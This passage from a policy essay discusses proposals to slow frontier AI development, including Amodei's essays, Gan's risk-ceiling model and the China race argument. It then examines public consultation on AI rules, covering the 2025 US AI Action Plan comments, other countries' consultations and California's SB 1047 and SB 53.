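Critics of the industry had the opposite complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's concern but argued that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

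### The November plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November, Amodei published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It partly answers Karpf's objection by calling for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

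Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In September, he had already described alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

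The charge of capture has some basis. A coordinated slowdown would let the leading companies keep their places, and Amodei's September essay presented it as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Large companies could also afford evaluators and audits more easily. But the waiting period would fall on the companies with the strongest models, and a company seeking light regulation would be unlikely to invite fifty states to add to it. The plan could benefit its author and still reduce risk. Whether it would protect the leaders unfairly depends largely on whether a smaller company that was catching up would have to follow the same rules.

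### China and the six-week delay

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He uses this race argument to limit how long a slowdown should last, not to oppose all restraint. American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

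*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

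Amodei suggests that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. But the case for an early pause also depends on a doubtful prediction, since China might use the pause to catch up.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

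The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would postpone more capable AI:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

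The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect and calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain. Those estimates also generously assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks can matter that much to Anthropic's commercial position even if it delays dangerous AI by only a few days. The estimate weakens the objection about China in this case, because a delay of a few days would hardly affect the American lead. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its next model, though the benefit would come from better security rather than from the later arrival of dangerous capabilities.

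### Gan's ceiling and deadline

The value of a delay therefore depends on what safety researchers can achieve during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows that a regulator can keep both the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and the delay to AI development below a fixed limit only if safety research is productive enough. Both commitments come from proposals by the AI Futures Project.

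In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among paying customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. A catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the monthly rate at which one occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Operating a powerful AI model and training a stronger one both add to the hazard. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model by the same proportion.

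The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows each milestone to be delayed by at most 12 months, so the laboratory has 30 months in all. The hazard ceiling is about 0.049 a month, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month from three companies together.

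Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory would have to halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety research, for a total of about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, so it could still keep both promises if the research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If the research were less productive than that, the laboratory could not keep both promises under any plan.

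This minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI itself. Gan therefore describes a workable plan in which the laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. Capability research then needs only an eighth of that computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

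| Plan | Productivity of safety research (Gan's assumption = 100%) | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan with more productive research | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this type: 7.5 months of safety research | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

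Service value is the model's measure of what customers get from AI. The year-long plan would reduce it by 13% over five years, and customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. They would recover most of the value later, when the AI models are much better and the laboratory has far more computing power, but a business that depended on AI might fail before then.

If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The workable plans are much safer because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

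### Judgments behind the 75%

The scenario's figures are estimates from the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of companies and the one year a rival would need to catch up. The Project also judged that government limits on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research, the most important number in the model, from that judgment by assuming that the limits would have the same effect as a 12-month pause.

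Other forecasters give much lower risks, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 5% and the ceiling were lowered in proportion, the required productivity would be the same. Customers would still lose 13% of the service value under the year-long plan, but the risk would fall only from 5% to about 0.3%, compared with 75% to 8% in Gan's main scenario. Gan does not convert risk into service value, so the model does not show whether either exchange is worthwhile.

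Slowing down can even increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing, because the world then spends longer with dangerous models. In that case, under Gan's scenario, a rule limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points. Amodei's waiting period is similar to the second rule but far shorter, so the 16.8-point figure does not measure its effect.

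The model is also relevant to Amodei's claim that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Gan finds that a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start of the 18 months if knowledge keeps its value. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is after about nine months. But waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, so a regulator unsure of the best moment would add little risk by starting early.

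A laboratory could also support safety research by taking computing power from customers instead of delaying its models. In the companion paper, Gan estimates that cutting customers' services by 11.5% during the 18 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This offers much less protection than the year-long plan, but it would not give China any extra time to catch up.

Enforcing the ceiling may be the hardest part. Outside assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. Lifland thinks disputes over such estimates are unavoidable for now and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check computing use more easily, though a company might still describe capability research as safety research.

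### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The annual risk δ and the productivity of safety research are facts about the world, though nobody knows them. Researchers could learn more about productivity by testing whether safety methods developed on one model still work on the next. The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is also largely factual. Neither wants a catastrophe or a Chinese victory, but Amodei expects an extra year or two of alignment work to help far more than Lifland does. Evidence on this would give one of them a reason to change position.

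The right value of γ is partly a moral question. Economists can estimate people's attitudes to risk from their insurance and investment choices, but a government cannot infer from a person's willingness to gamble with savings what it may do with everyone's lives. Jones has a reasonable moral reaction to log utility, finding it "unappealing" because it implies accepting any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

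How much this moral disagreement matters depends on how risky AI is. If δ is 2%, people with any of Jones's values for γ should agree to stop at once. If δ is 0.1%, someone with a γ of 2 would run the AI for about 27 years and accept a total risk of under 3%, while someone with log utility would run it for 940 years and accept 61%. Evidence that AI is fairly safe could therefore make this disagreement matter more.

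People also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future will probably consider the chance of extinction worse.

Caring about future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with a γ of 2, giving much more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Someone who believes that the present generation has no right to risk the existence of later ones will reject that calculation however well δ is estimated.

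## What consultation is meant to do, and how open calls for comment work

Governments often promise to resolve disagreements about safety rules, whether over facts or values, by consulting the people affected. Supporters claim that consultation can give officials facts they lack, show who would bear the burden of a decision, settle conflicts of values, and win acceptance for the result. A consultation can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

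### Four jobs and how to judge them

Officials seldom know how long a laboratory needs to test a model, or how often hiring software makes mistakes. A consultation succeeds at finding facts if officials learn something true and checkable that changes their estimate of what a rule would do. The number of replies hardly matters. If one engineer shows that a required test does not work on a common kind of model, officials should change the test even if 5,000 people wrote to support it.

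A consultation has to reach more people if it is meant to show who would lose from a policy. It succeeds if officials can name the groups that would lose and estimate each group's size and losses. Officials may learn from letters about a loss that nobody in the ministry had thought of, but they can't learn from them how common it is. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them will not write at all.

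Disagreements about values are harder to settle, because no fact can establish how many delayed products are worth one prevented injury. At best, consultation would bring people to agree on an answer, or at least on a fair way to choose one. More modestly, it would help officials learn exactly where people's values differ, and officials would then say openly whose values they had followed. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that AI policy is too complex, ambiguous and contested for officials to treat it as a technical problem, and recommends structured argument followed by a separate stage in which somebody makes the decision and answers for it.

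A consultation wins acceptance if people who dislike the decision still obey it and think the government had the right to make it. Measuring acceptance therefore means asking those people. Governments start at a disadvantage, because on average across OECD countries only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025). Acceptance alone is a poor measure of a consultation, since a government could also win it by pretending that comments mattered when they did not.

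*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviews 56 guidance documents on involving stakeholders when companies build AI systems. The benefits claimed in these documents include better knowledge of how people would use a system, earlier warning of risks and greater trust, as well as more public scrutiny of developers and a shift of power towards the people affected. A government consultation cannot shift much power by itself, because the government still makes the decision.

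### Three groups and no winner

Even if everyone affected replies honestly, adding up their views may not produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups reply to a consultation on frontier models, and officials must choose between no rule, a disclosure rule and a licensing rule. One group is made up of campaigners who want licensing and think disclosure is worse than no rule, because published reports would reassure the public without protecting it.

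| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | No rule | Disclosure | Licensing |
| Users | Disclosure | Licensing | No rule |
| Campaigners | Licensing | No rule | Disclosure |

Two of the three groups, developers and campaigners, prefer no rule to disclosure. Developers and users prefer disclosure to licensing, and users and campaigners prefer licensing to no rule. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the officials choose, two thirds of the people who replied would prefer one particular alternative.

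Counting first choices produces a tie, because each option is the first choice of one group. If officials instead give two points for a first choice and one for a second, the options still tie, with three points each.

Officials can still produce a winner by holding a vote between two options and then putting the winner against the third, but the order they choose determines the result. If the groups first choose between disclosure and licensing, disclosure wins and then loses to no rule. If they first choose between no rule and disclosure, no rule wins and then loses to licensing. If they first choose between licensing and no rule, licensing wins and then loses to disclosure. In each case, officials can truthfully report that the chosen option won the final vote by two to one.

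The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such method can respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two without making one person a dictator.

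Cycles do not always occur. If users made up 60% of respondents, disclosure would beat both alternatives. But in an open call, the size of each group depends on who chose to write, so a clear majority of respondents may not reflect a majority of the public.

### How discussion can break the cycle

The usual reply is that people's rankings can change when they talk to one another. The campaigners put disclosure last because they expect it to make the public complacent. Suppose a former safety inspector convinces them that published reports would provide the evidence for a licensing law later. They still want licensing most, but they now prefer disclosure to no rule. Disclosure then wins even though no group has changed its first choice, because users and campaigners prefer it to no rule, and developers and users prefer it to licensing.

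This works because all three groups now judge the options along one line, from the lightest rule to the strictest. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the median person's favourite cannot lose a vote against any other option. The median person and everyone who wants a lighter rule will support it over a stricter option, and the median person and everyone who wants a stricter rule will support it over a lighter one.

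List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen people read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. For each poll, they measured before and after the discussion the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to deliberate more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so the change was not just a by-product of growing consensus.

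The evidence is encouraging, but none of the polls was about AI. The effect was smaller on prominent issues, so it may be weaker for AI now that AI has become one. A common order can also be mistaken, since the campaigners may have been right that disclosure leads to complacency. People who respond to an open call do not meet, so they have no such discussion.

### The American call of 2025: the question and the replies

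In an open call, officials write a question, people send submissions, staff sort and summarise them, and officials decide. The US government completed these steps in less than six months for its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that American agencies making binding rules must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. The Action Plan was only advisory, so the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could use the comments as it liked. OSTP asked which "priority actions" the plan should include, according to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that published the replies.

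President Trump had already set the plan's goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an executive order that January. People who disagreed with this goal could say so, but they would not be answering the question. Later in 2025 the office asked which regulations were holding AI back. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported that industry "embraced it fully". People who valued a particular rule could have defended it, but a question about what to remove gave them less reason to write.

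More questions would not necessarily have produced better answers. When another federal agency, the NTIA, consulted on open models in 2024, it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few.

The call for the Action Plan was open from 6 February to 15 March 2025, a little over five weeks, although the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the period as seven weeks. The office received 10,068 responses. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, found that 9,313 came from individuals, about 40% of whom were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individuals' responses concerned AI and copyright, and many described the effect on artists.

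Ten thousand letters are a lot to read, but they come from only about one American in 34,000. Aaronson and Moreno fault the three consultations they studied for low participation, as none drew even 1% of the population. That is a strange standard, since 1% of Americans would be more than three million people. The more serious problem is that the letter writers choose themselves, so even 10,068 of them cannot show what share of Americans is worried about copyright. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually show that share to within about three percentage points.

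### Sorting ten thousand letters

Several outside groups have sorted the submissions, mostly with AI. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) first had two language models classify submissions by type of sender and the sender's outlook on AI. The models' labels matched for about 99% of sender types but only about 85% of outlooks. The researchers used the cheaper model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for the full set and corrected some of its mistakes by hand. They counted 16 submissions from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

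The last label, civil society, covers individuals, universities and civil rights groups, but also trade associations, the bank JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. It would be correct to say that 97% of the classified comments came from civil society, but this would badly mislead anyone who had not read the definitions.

Carvão and colleagues also discarded 485 letters as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One writer asked the government to bring data centres to Utah, and another called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Neither letter would help an official who wanted to know how to test a model, but the second contains a judgment about whether the country should want AI. A consultation meant to discover people's values would have to count it.

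The same applies to the copyright letters. IFP described more than 90% of the individual submissions as extremely short and non-substantive, and concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations. This is reasonable for a database of policy proposals, but it is a poor way to learn whom AI harms, because an illustrator who has lost half of her clients may report a real loss without proposing a policy.

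Organised campaigns make it harder to judge how common a reported loss is. In a study of 40 federal calls for comment on AI, Tran and colleagues removed copied and nearly copied comments. They print two nearly identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business serving entertainment companies. Both writers may be telling the truth, but officials can't infer from a shared text how many others have suffered the same loss. Officials could find out by surveying a random sample of illustrators.

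### What people asked for and what the plan adopted

IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' submissions. Infrastructure, which includes power stations, chip factories and data centres, appeared in 1,129 of them, and evidence about AI's risks appeared in 605. Frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risk.

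Companies disagreed, however. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted relief from differing state laws, while Anthropic wanted the government to require tests for capabilities that threaten national security. IBM preferred voluntary assessments. The investment firm True Ventures called assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable checks for bias.

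IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis published by an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 submissions from organisations. The table combines its findings with the requests that Carvão and colleagues describe:

| Request | Prominent supporters | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon, Google | Adopted |
| More data centres and electricity | Many organisations | Adopted, with faster permits and looser environmental rules |
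| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly adopted: agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations, including some that favoured light regulation | Not adopted, though the plan supports testing and research on how models work |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Not adopted |
| Copyright protection | Nearly all individuals and numerous organisations | Not mentioned |

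The plan also prioritised removing "woke AI" from government, which few organisations had requested. IAPP also counts the pressure on states as one of the administration's own ideas, but several large developers had asked for federal law to override state law, so the plan gave them part of what they wanted.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to compare the topics in the letters with those in the plan and reached a similar conclusion. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups wrote more about how to develop it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns.

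This does not show that companies changed the government's mind. President Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI before the call opened, so the plan might have favoured industry even if no company had commented. Better evidence of influence would be a proposal that officials first encountered in a submission and then adopted for the reason given there.

The call for comment clearly failed to settle the disagreement over values. Many artists believed that companies had stolen their work, and the plan did not address their complaint. The president responded to it in the speech launching the plan, arguing that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. He was entitled to reject the artists' view, however many letters supported it. But a written explanation of why innovation should come first would have given those who disagreed reasons they could examine and challenge.

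### Comments that officials acknowledge and reject

Other open calls have left people unsure whether anyone used their comments. Colombia's science ministry consulted on an AI roadmap for just over a week in early 2024. It received 73 replies, more than half from academics, and published the final version six days after the call closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones. However, it kept the draft's structure and content in the final roadmap and did not point out any changes.

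Australia did better. In 2023 its industry department spent about two months gathering 510 submissions and held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. In January 2024 it published a summary of what it had heard and its planned response, which included setting up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the governments they studied, including the United States, was responsive. That is too harsh on Australia, since they themselves link the expert group to public comments. The Australian consultation may have attracted extra interest because a royal commission reported at the same time on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

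A published response can still make comments seem more influential than they were. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect their rules in court.

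An agency can consult well and still reject most comments, because many contradict one another and some are wrong. If half the comments demand a stricter rule and half a looser one, officials must disappoint at least half of the commenters. It is also useful for an agency to give its reasons, because critics can then check them. But the number of comments an agency mentions does not measure their influence.

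Early research on American rulemaking found little sign that business had an unfair advantage. Later work with more data found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. None of this research was about AI, where many calls for comment have not yet led to a rule that researchers could compare with the comments.

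### Canada's task force and the UN's Global Dialogue

When Canada consulted on a new AI strategy in 2025, its government also appointed a task force, so it chose some of its advisers before anyone had offered a view. One member wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the thirty members focused on safety and that everyone else was there "to talk growth". That member was one of the four, and someone they classified as focused on growth, such as a member who worked on medical AI, might have cared about both growth and safety.

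If the account is accurate, its importance depends on what the task force was for. Four safety specialists may be enough to find facts, because a sound finding does not need majority support. They would be far too few if the government intended to settle questions of values by majority opinion among the members, because the choice of members would then have decided the answer. The United States published the letters it received, but Aaronson and Moreno say that Canada does not publish comments, for privacy reasons, so outsiders have less chance to check how Canada uses them.

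The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had created both the dialogue and an independent scientific panel, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Representatives of 170 countries met alongside companies and civil society groups. The dialogue reached a far wider range of governments than any national call for comment can, but no single body was ready to turn their views into a rule, and each country still decides for itself.

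Finlay (2026), writing with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, says in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the scientists who assess AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to one another. The scientific panel presented its first assessment in Geneva, but Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel for its evidence before the next meeting, in May 2027. They also want a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups attend.

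Both proposals would help establish facts and show who bears the burdens, but they would do little to settle disagreements about values. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but governments could read the same evidence and still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before anyone stops its release.

### Capture and the value of industry knowledge

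Consultation can also make policy worse if it leads to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the companies those officials may regulate.

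Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which issues officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These are the judgments of a small group, so they identify how capture could happen but don't measure how often it does.

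If agenda-setting matters most, an open call may come too late to prevent capture. An official who has already heard from companies that state laws are the main problem may ask the public how to fix state laws, and thousands of people can then reply freely to a question that industry helped to choose. Lobbying can also continue during joint drafting, as it did over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

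Regulatory capture is difficult to prove. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes is not enough proof, since officials may have had independent reasons for the same choice. Birhane (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, lists "regulation stifles innovation" among the narratives most often used to justify capture. But the claim can be true even when a lobbyist makes it. Some app developers withdrew products because of the GDPR, so officials should check such a claim instead of dismissing it because of who makes it.

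The best defence of industry's role is that companies know things nobody else does, such as how many staff hours their last safety test took or which protections failed before release. Even Wei and colleagues call industry participation an important part of making policy. A government that excluded developers could easily write a rule they can't follow, or an expensive one that prevents no harm.

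Companies do not seem to put much of this knowledge into their public letters, at least in a form that others can check. Tran and colleagues analysed the sources in 2,664 substantial comments on AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in open calls.

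Citations are weaker evidence of who is honest. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of choices available to officials, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But they also suggest that the groups use whatever sources support their position, as an advocate would. The researchers did not examine how commenters used each citation. A company's own test records might be more informative than twenty articles.

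The argument for drawing on industry knowledge therefore supports a different procedure from the one companies usually prefer. If a developer says that a test would delay its models by three months, officials can ask for records of earlier tests, in confidence if necessary, and have independent specialists examine them. They can also ask a rival that already runs the test how long it takes. A company with a sound case would lose little, and officials would no longer have to choose between trusting the industry and ignoring it.

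## An expert panel: California from SB 1047 to SB 53

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first state law to set safety rules for the largest AI models. He also asked three experts how the state should regulate such models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The governor's office said it built on the experts' recommendations. Some of the differences between the two bills come from the experts' report, and others from the veto or from bargaining in the legislature after the experts had finished.

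### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether it had been followed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

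SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model after training if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged this risk itself, without needing an official's approval for the release, but an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year from 2026. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

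Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offence, according to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat.

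### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill's supporters thought the possible harm was too serious to leave to voluntary promises. The same committee's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who believed in the technology's benefits but warned that losing control of it could lead to human extinction. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three advocacy groups that backed the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

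OpenAI opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, and the Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that small companies could build models as risky as those of large ones. Anthropic later complained of the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The committee quoted letters making both criticisms in a second analysis in September 2025, also called *SB 53* (2025).

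In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any California AI law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

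Not all of these reasons favour a lighter law. If small models can be just as dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more developers. The complaint about use is sound for ordinary harm but weak for catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails. The demand for evidence was harder to answer, and Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough.

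### The working group and its draft

Newsom gave the task to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They recruited 20 colleagues from their own institutions. Nobody represented an AI company, a union or a consumer group, although Li had once been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud.

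On 18 March 2025 the group published a draft, which 24 outside experts reviewed, and invited comments through an online form until 8 April. According to the news site CalMatters, the draft pleased people who had fought over SB 1047. A representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised its care in surveying existing law, and a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which backs stricter rules, found "something for people on both sides". But Jonathan Mehta Stein, of a group that campaigns for AI laws to protect voters, thought its main message to California was to wait and see, and he asked for recommendations that legislators could act on.

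The group received more than 60 submissions, far fewer than the 10,068 that Washington received for its AI Action Plan. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) appeared on 17 June. It summarises the comments by topic, without naming the commenters, and lists the revisions. The group had strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, discussed whether compulsory disclosure might violate free speech, and put more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition.

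It is hard to tell how many of these changes the comments caused, because the group also credits its own further review and the pace of events. Some of the most important additions cannot have come from the public. The final report cites new evidence that models could help novices make biological weapons, including safety reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that the companies published after the comment deadline.

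The group also rejected some of the feedback. Commenters objected to its comparison of AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, pointing out that AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues kept the comparison but said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Stein had wanted specific proposals, but the final report still takes no position on any bill.

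### The report's reasoning

Newsom had asked for evidence, but the worst harms have not happened yet. A government that acts early may write a useless rule, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Bommasani and colleagues argue that simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries should count as evidence alongside recorded harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on waiting for victims, but physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands frontier models, and the report says that AI testing lacks a rigorous science. The group therefore recommends rules that produce evidence as well as rules that rely on it.

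The report's main example is disclosure. It argues that companies could disclose more with little or no harm to innovation, because they already produce much of the information for their own purposes. On an index of developers' openness, the average score in 2024 was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The report says the industry is not yet "at the Pareto frontier", the economists' term for what is here called the trade-off curve. The claim is plausible for a safety report that a company has already written. But the group says only that it "strongly" believes the claim, and does not estimate the cost of disclosure or the safety gained.

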